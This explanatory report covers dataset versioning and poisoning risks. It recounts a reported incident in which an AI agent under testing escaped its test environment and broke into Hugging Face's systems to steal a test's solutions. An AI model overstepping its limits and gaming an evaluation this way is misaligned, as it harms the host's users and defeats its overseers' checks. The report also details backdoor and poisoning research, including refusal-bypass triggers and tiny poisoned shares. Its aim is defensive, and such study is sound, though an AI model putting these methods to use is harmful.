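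### An intruder in the hosting platform

In the cases so far, the user could rely on the host, but in July 2026 an intruder broke into part of the Hugging Face Hub's own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a dataset that caused the company's processing servers to run malicious code. The intruder then collected credentials and used them to reach several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

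The intruder was an AI agent. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind it, but its later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, attributes the attack to an agent that OpenAI was testing. The test measured how well the agent could find and exploit software flaws. The agent escaped from its test environment, and Hugging Face believes it broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's solutions.

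In its July 16 notice, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). According to the later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, the intruder accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and no other customer-facing datasets were affected.

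This is credible because the company had logs from its own systems and recovered some of the agent's logs, and because the agent was apparently trying to read data rather than change them. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But the statement describes what investigators found and doesn't establish what the intruder could have done. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the absence of an unauthorized software package does not prove that nobody had write access. The same reasoning applies to datasets. An intruder with similar access and a different goal might have tried to alter a popular dataset, and the public reports don't show how far such an attempt would have got.

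A team that saved the content hashes of its datasets before July 9 can check the files without relying on the company's statement. It can download the same files again, calculate their hashes and compare them with the saved ones. It should calculate the new hashes on its own machine, because an intruder who can change a file on the host might also be able to change the hash that the host displays.

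Hugging Face also advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Maintainers of shared datasets have the most reason to do so, since a stolen write token would put everyone who uses their data at risk.

### What carries over from software to datasets

None of these studies and incident reports documents a confirmed case of someone moving a dataset's tag to deliver poisoned data. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because Rapaport and colleagues looked at code, and the people who investigated tj-actions and Trivy had no reason to look at datasets.

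The same mechanism works on the Hub's dataset repositories because they use the same kind of tag. Stolen tokens also work the same way there, and an attacker could copy the details of an old commit, as the Trivy attackers did.

The frequencies for software do not apply to datasets. Moved tags could be rarer in datasets because many have only one or two releases, whereas software developers publish releases often and sometimes correct them in a hurry. They could also be more common, because software developers have had years of warnings about moving tags, while researchers who upload a dataset once may never have heard them.

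People who poison datasets probably have different motives as well. The attackers in both software cases wanted passwords and tokens, which they could collect as soon as a project ran the build step. Someone who poisons a dataset has to wait until others train a model on it and put that model to use. Ordinary criminals may find this too slow and uncertain. Poisoning is more plausible from an attacker who wants to influence a particular model or test result.

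A poisoned dataset would also be harder to discover. To steal a password, malicious software has to act, for example by writing to a log or contacting an outside server, which gives defenders a chance to notice it. The Trivy team took about three hours to do so. A changed label does nothing that a security tool would recognise, and its effect on a model may not show up in ordinary tests, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring for datasets than for software.

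### Judging a particular dataset

A team can check each floating reference on its list for signs that one of these routes is open. Most of the information is public, and a maintainer can usually supply the rest.

| Who might change the data | What raises the risk | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer or a colleague | Many people with write access, or a tag that has moved before | The commit history, and hashes saved from earlier downloads |
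| The holder of a stolen token | Automated uploads, or a recent security incident at the publisher | The maintainer's documentation and security notices |
| The new owner of an abandoned name | An inactive account, or data on other people's websites | The account's recent activity, and the files themselves, which may contain only links |
| An intruder in the host | An incident since the team last checked the data | The host's announcements |

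Suppose the example project from the previous section loads "org/reviews" from a university group. Twelve people can write to the repository, and a script uploads new reviews every night with a token stored on a shared server. Any of the twelve could make a mistake, and anyone who gets into the server could take the token. However, the project uses the reviews only as additional training data and can easily postpone an update.

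The project also downloads a table of 200 test questions from the personal website of a student who has since left the university. Only one person can change the file today, but if the student stops paying for the domain, anyone can buy it and put different questions at the same address. There is no commit history that would show the change, and the test set is small. The team should deal with this file first. It can save a copy now, ask the student to confirm that the copy is correct, and load the questions from that copy.

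## How small a harmful change to a dataset can be

In experiments since 2025, researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models with dataset changes of about 250 rows. Maintainers often describe a new version of a dataset as a minor correction, and a team that reads "fixed 250 rows" in the release note may update without looking further, because 250 rows out of a million seem too few to affect a model.

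How much an attacker has to change depends on how developers use the dataset. Developers first pretrain a language model, training it to predict text on a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. They also test it on evaluation data, where an attacker may need to change only a few answers.

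### 250 documents in pretraining

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the pretraining data. Larger models train on more data, so attacking them would take more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mostly from UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

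The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Some models of the two smaller sizes were instead trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones, and these taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. A hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger is called a backdoor.

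The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference.

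The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one in 620,000 of the larger model's training documents was poisoned.

These are shares of everything the model trained on. Developers usually combine many datasets, so the share is larger within the one dataset an attacker controls. In a dataset of a million documents, 250 changed rows are 0.025 percent, still few enough that a reviewer reading a small random sample would probably miss them all. The number of rows can also understate a change. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get only one web page into the training data could make that page longer, so a team should also check how much text has changed.

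The main limitation is that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Earlier researchers had found such behaviours harder to plant.

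Anthropic also argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any data into a training set. This argument is reasonable when the attacker publishes web pages and hopes that a developer collects them, but it is less reassuring when the attacker can move a dataset's tag or add to its branch. Such an attacker can choose which rows to change, whereas split-view poisoning works only for files on domains that the attacker can buy.

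### Medical misinformation in 0.001 percent of the text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a public text collection for pretraining language models, with medical misinformation. Unlike a backdoor, which does nothing until someone uses the trigger, this change affects ordinary use.

According to the study's supplement, the researchers first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was a clean baseline, and the other six were trained on text that was 0.5 or 1 percent misinformation. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. To judge the harm, the researchers read hundreds of passages the models wrote about medical subjects.

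The researchers then reduced the amount of misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent) with false claims about vaccines led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 articles. The 100 billion tokens match the size of the larger models' training data.

The effect may be smaller than it sounds, because the 4.8 percent increase could be a relative change rather than 4.8 percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time, a relative increase of that size would raise the rate only to about 21 percent. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001 percent level, but that figure includes any errors the model would have made anyway.

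More worryingly, standard tests did not reveal the change. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, notes that the poisoned model's scores stayed the same on common benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. The benchmarks in this study included medical exams, but these cover many subjects, and only a few of their questions are likely to concern vaccines. A team that checks a new dataset version by training a model and looking at its overall score could easily miss such a narrow change.

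The models were small by current standards, and in these tests they only continued text, so the result does not show how much of the misinformation would survive the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. It also does not show that 2,000 articles would be enough in a much larger collection, because the researchers described the amount of poison mainly as a share of the text.

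### 50 to 90 rows in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned rows still mattered more than their share in fine-tuning datasets, which are much smaller. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, some of which taught the model to answer in German after a trigger. At all three sizes, the backdoor worked more than 80 percent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned rows.

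The number of bad rows needed depends on the training settings. With 1,000 rows in total, it ranged from 20 to 90 as the researchers varied the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes in response to each example. A person who alters a shared dataset usually doesn't know which settings its users will choose. The maintainer usually doesn't know either, and so cannot calculate a safe number of bad rows.

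In another experiment, the researchers planted a more dangerous backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests as usual but complied when the trigger was present. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

```
S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)
```

Here S is the share of triggered requests for which the backdoor works, n is the number of rows in the dataset, and p is the number of poisoned rows. By this formula, S reaches 80 percent with about 30 poisoned rows in a dataset of 1,000 rows and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas might also fit their data, so the slow growth in the number of poisoned rows needed is more reliable than the exact numbers.

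*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a similar threshold of roughly 50 examples for another fine-tuning backdoor. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a type of fine-tuning attack whose success depended on the share of poisoned rows, not their number.

Preference data, a third kind of training data, may be harder to poison. Each row contains two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better, and developers use these comparisons to adjust how a model responds. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10 percent of the pairs so that the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI. The models learned to favour the poisoned answer in nearly all of those pairs, but they expressed the view much less reliably when answering new prompts.

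| Type of change | Poisoned rows | Total training data | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, 600 million parameters | 250 documents | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% of tokens |
| Gibberish after a trigger, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% of tokens |
| Vaccine misinformation | 2,000 articles | 100 billion tokens | 0.001% of tokens |
| German after a trigger, small fine-tuning set | 50 to 90 | 1,000 rows | 5% to 9% of rows |
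| German after a trigger, large fine-tuning set | 50 to 90 | 100,000 rows | 0.05% to 0.09% of rows |
| Negative view of AI, preference data | 1,000 in a set of 10,000 | For example, 10,000 pairs | 10% of pairs |

The change in the last row would be hard to pass off as a minor correction, because a list of changes would include a tenth of the dataset. The fine-tuning backdoor in the small dataset would also stand out if anyone looked, but in the large dataset the same 50 to 90 rows could pass for routine maintenance.

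Ordinary test scores are also a poor check for poisoned data. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (October 2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned medical data, and the poisoned models scored close to the clean ones on medical benchmarks.

### How later training weakens the effect

Models are usually trained on more than one dataset before they are used, and later training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, the opposite of what the backdoor had taught. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30 percent. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in the model with 6.9 billion parameters.

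This was easier than the task a real team would face, because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and could train against it directly. More general training also helped in some cases. When Llama 3.1 8B saw all the poisoned rows at the start of fine-tuning and only harmless data afterwards, the backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 rows. But additional pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly.

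Souly and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. Those researchers planted the backdoors after pretraining and used different methods, so their results don't directly contradict those of Souly and colleagues. Still, given the earlier results, a team should not count on later training to remove a poisoned version's effects.

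The order in which a team uses its datasets matters when deciding which updates to examine first. Several rounds of further training usually follow pretraining, and any of them might weaken a backdoor, but little or no training follows the last fine-tuning dataset. A change of 100 rows in that dataset therefore probably deserves more attention than the same change in a large pretraining collection.

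### Rows with nothing visibly wrong

A reviewer who looks at every changed row will catch gibberish, and a doctor may recognise false claims about vaccines. Some harmful changes would pass even this kind of review.

In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned row has a correct label. The invented phrase in the earlier film-review example could work this way if it appeared only in reviews that really are favourable. Someone who checked each review against its label would find no mistakes, because the harm comes from the pattern across the rows.

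*HalluProbe* (2026) explains that automated checks for wrong labels or unusual label proportions are less effective against this method for the same reason. But it also describes clean-label backdoors, which leave the labels correct, as generally less effective than those with changed labels. According to *The 'Sure' Trap*, they often require a larger share of poisoned data. An attacker who wants each row to look right may therefore have to change more rows, which makes the whole update more noticeable.

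In subliminal learning, the poisoned data seem unrelated to the behaviour they cause. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told one language model, the teacher, that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then answered "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

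No single list of numbers contains a message about cats. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. So in at least some models, much of the signal lies in the overall frequencies, which a person can't see by reading individual rows.

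In the original experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, the pretrained model from which developers make more specialised ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) still describes this as a condition. Tang and colleagues found that it is not strictly necessary, but that the effect is usually much weaker without it. They compared each student with control models that had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

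| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues observed it when they trained a small set of additional parameters using LoRA, a common method that takes relatively little compute, but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find it with full training, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

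The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers when the question came with the introductory instructions used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without those instructions. An attacker who doesn't know how others will train and use their models can't rely on such an effect.

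The change is also large. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, all written by the biased teacher. In a shared dataset, this would look like an update in which the maintainer regenerated every row with a different model. Comparing the two versions would show that everything had changed, but a reviewer could not tell whether the new rows were safe by reading them. The team would need to know which model generated them, what instructions it had, and whether it is related to the model the team plans to train.

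### Ten changed answers in a benchmark

Evaluation data are easier to manipulate because the attacker doesn't have to influence a model's training. In the earlier example of a 500-question test, changing ten answers in the key could raise or lower a model's score by up to two points, for instance from 80 percent to 82 or 78. If the attacker chose the ten questions at random, the model would have answered about eight of them correctly, and its score would fall by about 1.6 points.

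A change of this size would hardly surprise anyone, because benchmark scores have a margin of error. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the benchmark contained a different set of similar questions. For a score p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a reader could reasonably attribute a fall from 80 to 78 percent to chance.

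The same calculation for four benchmarks in Alber and colleagues' study shows how much the result depends on the number of questions. The last column gives the fewest changed answers that can move a score by at least one standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Largest shift from 10 changed answers | Standard error at 80% | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professional medicine | 265 | 3.8 points | 2.5 points | 7 |
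| PubMedQA | 500 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 9 |
| MedQA (English) | 1,273 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 15 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 41 |

Even for HellaSwag, a test of common sense with over 10,000 questions, changing 41 answers in the answer key, or about 0.4 percent, would be enough.

The gap between two models can shift by twice as much as either model's score. If an attacker picks ten questions from a 500-question benchmark that model A answers correctly and model B answers incorrectly, and changes the key to B's answers, A loses two points and B gains two. A could go from three points ahead to one point behind. A release note that said "corrected ten answers" would state the number of changes accurately, and it would resemble the notes that honest maintainers publish whenever they find mistakes.

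If only the answer key has changed, a team that saved its model's answers can measure the effect exactly by grading them against both the old key and the new one. The model doesn't have to run again, so any difference in the score comes from the key. The standard error doesn't apply to this difference, because it allows for a different choice of questions, and the questions here are the same in both versions. The team can then look up the ten changed answers and decide which key is right.

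## Comparing two dataset versions, and why it is rarely done

If ten answers in a benchmark change, a team can check them in an afternoon once it knows which ones they are. In a training set with millions of rows, finding the changed rows can take more work than reading them. The host shows that a new version exists and usually which files differ, but not which rows.

Nobody seems to have measured how often dataset users compare versions, so the view that they rarely do rests on indirect evidence. There is good evidence that storage formats hide small changes, previews show only part of a large dataset, and few publishers list what they changed, which makes comparison harder. It is also plausible that there is too much to read and that nobody on the team has the job of reading it, but the research on this studied software developers.

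### Small changes that alter whole files

A small text file is easy to compare. Git marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign, so the changed label in the toy dataset of film reviews would appear as one removed line and one added line.

For a large file stored with Git LFS, Git compares only the short pointer files that stand in for the old and new versions, so one changed label in a two-gigabyte file appears as a new hash. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, Git LFS detects only that a file has changed and then stores the whole file again. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* gives the example of a user who edits one line of metadata in a model file of several gigabytes and has to upload the whole file again.

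Many large datasets are in Parquet, a compressed binary format for tables that people can't read in a text editor. Comparing the bytes of two Parquet files doesn't help much either. Hugging Face's *Parquet Content-Defined Chunking* (2025) warns that minor changes to the data can produce entirely different bytes.

This happens because Parquet divides a table into groups of rows, for example 1,000 at a time, and compresses each group separately. Suppose a maintainer deletes row 500. The old row 1,001 moves up into the first group, old row 2,001 into the second, and so on to the end of the file. That one deletion slightly changes the contents of every group, so every group compresses to different bytes.

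In an earlier post, Hugging Face tested two remedies. The first was to turn off compression, which made unchanged parts easier to recognise but made the files nearly twice as large. The second was to start a new group of rows wherever a hash of the row's key met a certain condition, instead of after a fixed number of rows. Deleting a row then changed only the group around it. Hugging Face described this second remedy as a quick and inefficient demonstration. It also works only if the publisher writes the files that way.

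A maintainer can even change every file without changing a single record. Publishers usually split a large dataset into many files, called shards. If a publisher goes from 50 shards to 64, or shuffles the rows, almost every file gets a new content hash. Publishers do both for ordinary reasons, such as faster downloads or a better mix of examples during training. But an attacker who wants to hide 250 changed rows could also shuffle the dataset in the same commit. The list of changed files would then include nearly every file, so it wouldn't help anyone find the 250 rows.

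### Previews that show part of the data

The easiest way to look at a dataset on the Hub is the table on its web page. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the table shows 100 rows at a time, so a dataset of ten million rows fills 100,000 pages.

Large datasets also run into size limits. Users can page through a whole Parquet dataset, but they can search, filter and sort only the first 5 gigabytes. For datasets in other formats, the table shows only the first 5 gigabytes, and for some of the biggest datasets it shows only the first 100 rows.

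Hugging Face says the first 5 gigabytes "should be a large enough sample to represent the full dataset accurately". That is reasonable for seeing what the data look like, but an attacker can put the changed rows further down. The charts above the columns don't help either, since changing 250 labels out of ten million shifts each label's share by only 0.0025 percentage points. The page describes no function for comparing two versions.

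### What version numbers reveal about a change

Software developers often use semantic versioning, a convention in which a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. They raise the first number for a change that may break other people's programs, the second for a new feature, and the third for a small correction. A dataset user may therefore assume that an update from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 is too small to matter.

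The best evidence on whether version numbers are reliable comes from models on the Hugging Face Hub. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models. Only 3,471 (6.64 percent) had a version such as "v2" or "v1.1" in their names. Yet the repositories' histories contained 524,419 changes to weight files, which store a model's parameters. These made up about 41 percent of all file changes, and very few of these weight changes came with a new version name.

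The researchers then took a sample of the models with version names and looked for an earlier or later release of each one. They found none for more than half of the sample. Among the pairs they could compare, the weight files differed in 67 percent of the major releases (such as "v1" to "v2") and 48 percent of the minor ones (such as "v1.1" to "v1.2"). About a third of the major releases therefore seemed to have the same weights as the other version.

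These percentages are probably too low, because the researchers compared the sizes of the weight files, not their contents. Retraining a model on different data usually leaves its file size unchanged, just as the toy dataset's training file stayed the same size after the label changed. Measuring by file size may also explain part of the gap between major and minor releases. In 13 percent of the major pairs but none of the minor pairs, the developer had switched to a different base model, which often changes the size.

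For the pairs with different weights, the researchers also read the documentation and sorted the changes into nine categories. In six of these, including changes to the training data, they found no statistically significant difference between major and minor releases. They suggest that developers often choose version numbers arbitrarily. This may go a little too far, since with only 71 major and 40 minor pairs they could have missed a real difference. Still, a user who skipped every minor release would have missed many changed models.

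Tags may not be much more informative. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200,000 commits and 1,200 releases of models on the Hub and found that releases tend to combine significant updates, particularly to the documentation. A new tag may therefore reflect a rewritten README.

Some dataset publishers have clear rules for numbering versions, but the numbers don't always reflect how much has changed. *DRAGOn* (2025) describes a benchmark for systems that look up documents before they answer a question. The benchmark's publishers raise the middle number automatically with every release, for instance from 1.10.0 to 1.11.0. The number shows which release is newer, but not how many new questions it contains.

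*Hypergraphx-data* (Lotito, Betti and colleagues, 2026) presents a more carefully versioned collection of 103 network datasets. The researchers raise the first number in the version when they add or remove parts of a network, the second when they add descriptive information, and the third when they correct errors in existing descriptions. They also keep a changelog that details what changed in each version.

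Even this good system would give a poisoned version a number that suggests a minor change. Under similar rules, changing 250 labels in a dataset of film reviews would count as a correction and raise only the last part of the version number. An attacker who can publish a version can also choose its number, regardless of the rules.

### Missing lists of changes

Most popular datasets have no comparable changelog. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public hosts. None had an erratum (a list of known mistakes and corrections) or explained how the publisher handles older versions.

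The researchers found some information about updates for 38 of the datasets: all 25 on Hugging Face, 13 on Kaggle, and none on OpenML or the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The Hugging Face datasets probably all had it largely because the site shows when a repository last changed. The researchers make a similar point about other items that were present on one host and almost absent on another. A date or a commit history counts as information about updates, but it doesn't list the changed records.

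The study covered only each dataset's download page, so it would have missed a changelog in a paper or on a project's own website. Some of the datasets may also have had nothing to correct, since only 30 of the 100 showed an update after January 1, 2021. The first version of the study dates from 2023, so practices may have improved since.

A changelog is useful even if a team doesn't trust the publisher, because the team can compare it with the actual changes. If the publisher reports 250 corrected labels and the comparison shows 250 altered labels and 40 altered texts, the team should ask about the 40 texts. But an attacker can write a changelog that matches the altered data, so a match doesn't prove that the changes are harmless.

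### Updates that people accept without reading

In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 285 software developers who use the Rust programming language. Only 24 percent said they always or often review a package's changes before adding or updating it. The true share may be even lower, because only 14 percent of those invited took part, and developers who care about reviews were perhaps more likely to answer.

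In their written answers, 44 developers said they skim the changes for anything noteworthy, for example by reading the changelog. Another 29 said reviewing everything is too hard, and 32 trusted the wider community and its tools to catch problems. 28 said they look more closely at a package when they first add it than when they update it. That habit would help an attacker who poisons a dataset after people have examined and accepted it.

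Users can't be sure that the publisher has reviewed the changes for them. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, looked for signs that a second person had approved the code in 24,610 updates to popular packages. Only 11 percent of the updates had a complete review, and 36.5 percent had none. The median update changed 51 lines. If maintainers often don't review 51 lines of code, few seem likely to review 20,000 rows of data, though nobody appears to have studied this.

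Software teams at least get a reminder. GitHub's Dependabot service proposes updates to a project's packages, and someone usually has to accept or reject each one. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) describes a study of 2,904 JavaScript projects whose developers accepted most of Dependabot's security updates, often within a day.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), however, cites research from 2017 in which projects accepted only about a third of automated update proposals. One of the developers' main concerns was that it was hard to understand what an update would do. The two results may differ because security fixes seem more urgent than ordinary updates. A quick acceptance also doesn't show whether anyone read the changes.

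With a floating reference to a dataset, new data arrive with the next run, and nobody receives a proposed update to accept or reject. A team that wants the versions compared has to assign someone in advance and block each update until that person has compared them.

### Making a row-level diff

A row-level diff lists the records added, removed or altered between two versions. Because it compares records rather than files, compression, sharding and shuffling don't affect it.

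The team should download both versions by commit hash into separate, empty folders and load them with the same software. It should compare the files that its training script will load, even if the publisher also offers the source material. Imtiaz and Williams found that a fifth of the software updates contained at least one file missing from the package's public source code. Many of these files had a harmless explanation, but someone who read only the source code would not have seen them.

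The next step is to normalise the records, which means writing each one in a standard form. If the old version stores a review's label before its text and the new version stores the text first, the record hasn't changed, so the program should sort the fields by name before comparing them. It should also treat missing values the same way in both versions and leave out fields that change with every export, such as the file's date. It should keep the name of the split ("train" or "test") in the record, because otherwise the comparison would miss a test question that someone has moved into the training data.

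It is easy to normalise too much. A program that converts all letters to lower case or deletes unusual characters will hide any change that involves only capitalisation or those characters, and an attacker can use a rare character or spelling as a trigger. If a new version contains thousands of harmless formatting changes, the team can compare it with the old one twice, once strictly and once loosely. Rows that differ only in the strict comparison go into a separate group, and someone should still read a few of them.

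The program then computes a hash of each normalised record and compares the two collections of hashes. For records that consist of text and numbers, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
import hashlib, json
from collections import Counter

def row_hash(row):
    text = json.dumps(row, sort_keys=True, ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).digest()

old = Counter(row_hash(row) for row in old_rows)
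new = Counter(row_hash(row) for row in new_rows)

removed = old - new
added = new - old
```

Here `old_rows` and `new_rows` supply the records one at a time. The program keeps only the hashes, which are 32 bytes each, or 320 megabytes for ten million rows. Python needs several times that much memory to organise them. The team then goes through both versions again and saves the full text of every record whose hash is in `removed` or `added`.

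The program counts how often each hash occurs because datasets can contain duplicates. If an attacker adds 250 copies of a row that was already in the dataset, a program that only checks whether each record exists will find no difference, even though a model trained on the new version will process that row 250 more times.

The team has to hash each image or sound recording separately and put the hash in the record in place of the file. If a dataset contains only links, the team has to download the linked files for both versions, because comparing the links can't detect split-view poisoning.

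At this point, an altered record appears as one removed row and one added row. To match them, the team needs a key, a value that identifies the record in both versions. In the toy dataset, this could be a review number:

| Review number | Field | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | label | negative | positive |

Many datasets have no such number. If the team mainly wants to find changed labels, it can use the text of the review as the key. If the text may have changed too, a program can match each added row to the most similar removed row, though this is slower and less reliable. Whatever the team uses as the key, it should check that each key occurs only once in each version. If an attacker gives the altered records new keys, the program can't match them by key, but they will still appear in the lists of removed and added rows.

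The row-level diff ignores row order, which is usually what a team wants. But poisoned rows may have a stronger effect if they come late in training, so a team that trains on the rows in their published order should also check whether the order has changed.

The comparison also can't reveal poison that both versions contain, so it is only as good as the team's reasons for trusting the old version.

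### Summarising the changes before reading them

Suppose a dataset contains ten million film reviews from three websites. A new version alters 20,000 of them, and the release note mentions "repaired characters and corrected labels". An attacker has changed the labels of 250 reviews from site C to "positive". The numbers in this summary are invented:

| Source | Reviews | Altered reviews | Changed to "positive" | Changed to "negative" |
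|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 6,000,000 | 11,900 | 610 | 590 |
| Site B | 3,600,000 | 7,700 | 380 | 395 |
| Site C | 400,000 | 400 | 262 | 3 |

Site C stands out because almost all of its altered reviews changed from "negative" to "positive", while on sites A and B the changes go in both directions about equally often. Counting the changes would not reveal this, since only 0.1 percent of site C's reviews changed, compared with about 0.2 percent for the other two sites. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a fault in the program that collected the reviews, but a person should look at these rows first.

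Similar summaries by split, text length and changed field are also useful. For text, the team can also count short phrases in the old and new versions of the altered rows. A phrase that occurs 250 times in the new rows and never in the old ones would be at the top of a list ranked by increase in count. This could expose a trigger even if every label is correct.

An attacker who expects these summaries can spread the changes over all three sites, make some corrections in the opposite direction and vary the wording. That takes more work, and it may weaken the poison if the model has to learn from varied examples. But the reading is still necessary even when a summary shows nothing unusual.

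### How many changed rows to read

If an update changes only a few hundred rows, the team should read them all. For larger updates it has to read a sample, and the row-level diff makes that sample far more useful.

Suppose a dataset of ten million rows contains 250 poisoned ones, all of them new in the latest version. For a random sample, the chance that it includes at least one poisoned row is approximately

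```
1 − (1 − k/N)^n
```

where N is the number of rows the reviewer draws from, k is the number of poisoned rows among them, and n is the number of rows in the sample. The following table gives the results for k = 250.

| Where the sample comes from | Rows (N) | Chance with 200 rows | Rows needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 10,000,000 | 0.5% | About 119,000 |
| An update with a million changed rows | 1,000,000 | 5% | About 11,900 |
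| An update with 20,000 changed rows | 20,000 | 92% | About 240 |

A reviewer who spends half a minute on each row can read 200 rows in less than two hours. Without a diff, that review would almost certainly miss the poisoned rows, because 199 out of 200 such samples would contain only clean rows. Reading enough of the whole dataset to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a poisoned row would take about 1,000 hours.

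The middle row of the table shows that the way a publisher prepares an update affects how hard it is to review. If the publisher changes the spacing in a million rows and corrects 250 labels in the same update, a sample of 200 changed rows will probably miss all the corrected labels. The team can often solve this by separating the formatting changes from the rest. If the publisher has rewritten a million texts, the team can't separate the changes this way, and the reviewer would need about 100 hours to check the 11,900 rows.

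The sample also has to be random. Reading the first 200 changed rows gives no such guarantee, because the attacker may have put the poisoned rows at the end.

A reviewer can combine a random sample with some rows from each source. In the example with three websites, a random sample of 200 would include only about four rows from site C, two or three of them poisoned. If the reviewer also reads ten altered rows from site C, about six of those will be poisoned. Six suspicious labels in ten rows are much easier to notice than two or three in 200.

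The 92 percent in the table is the chance that the sample contains a poisoned row, but the reviewer may read that row without noticing anything wrong. If the reviewer recognises half of the poisoned rows they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to 71 percent. If they recognise one in five, it falls to 39 percent. If each poisoned row looks correct on its own, the chance could be close to zero, however many rows the reviewer reads.

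### What the available tools show

Several tools can compare versions of a dataset, but most compare only files. The entries for DVC, lakeFS and Dolt describe how these tools have worked for some years and are worth checking against the current documentation.

| Tool | Smallest unit it compares | What 250 changed labels in one large file look like |
|---|---|---|
| Git, for small text files | A line | 250 removed lines and 250 added lines |
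| Git LFS | A file | A new hash |
| DVC | A file | One modified file |
| lakeFS | A file | One changed file |
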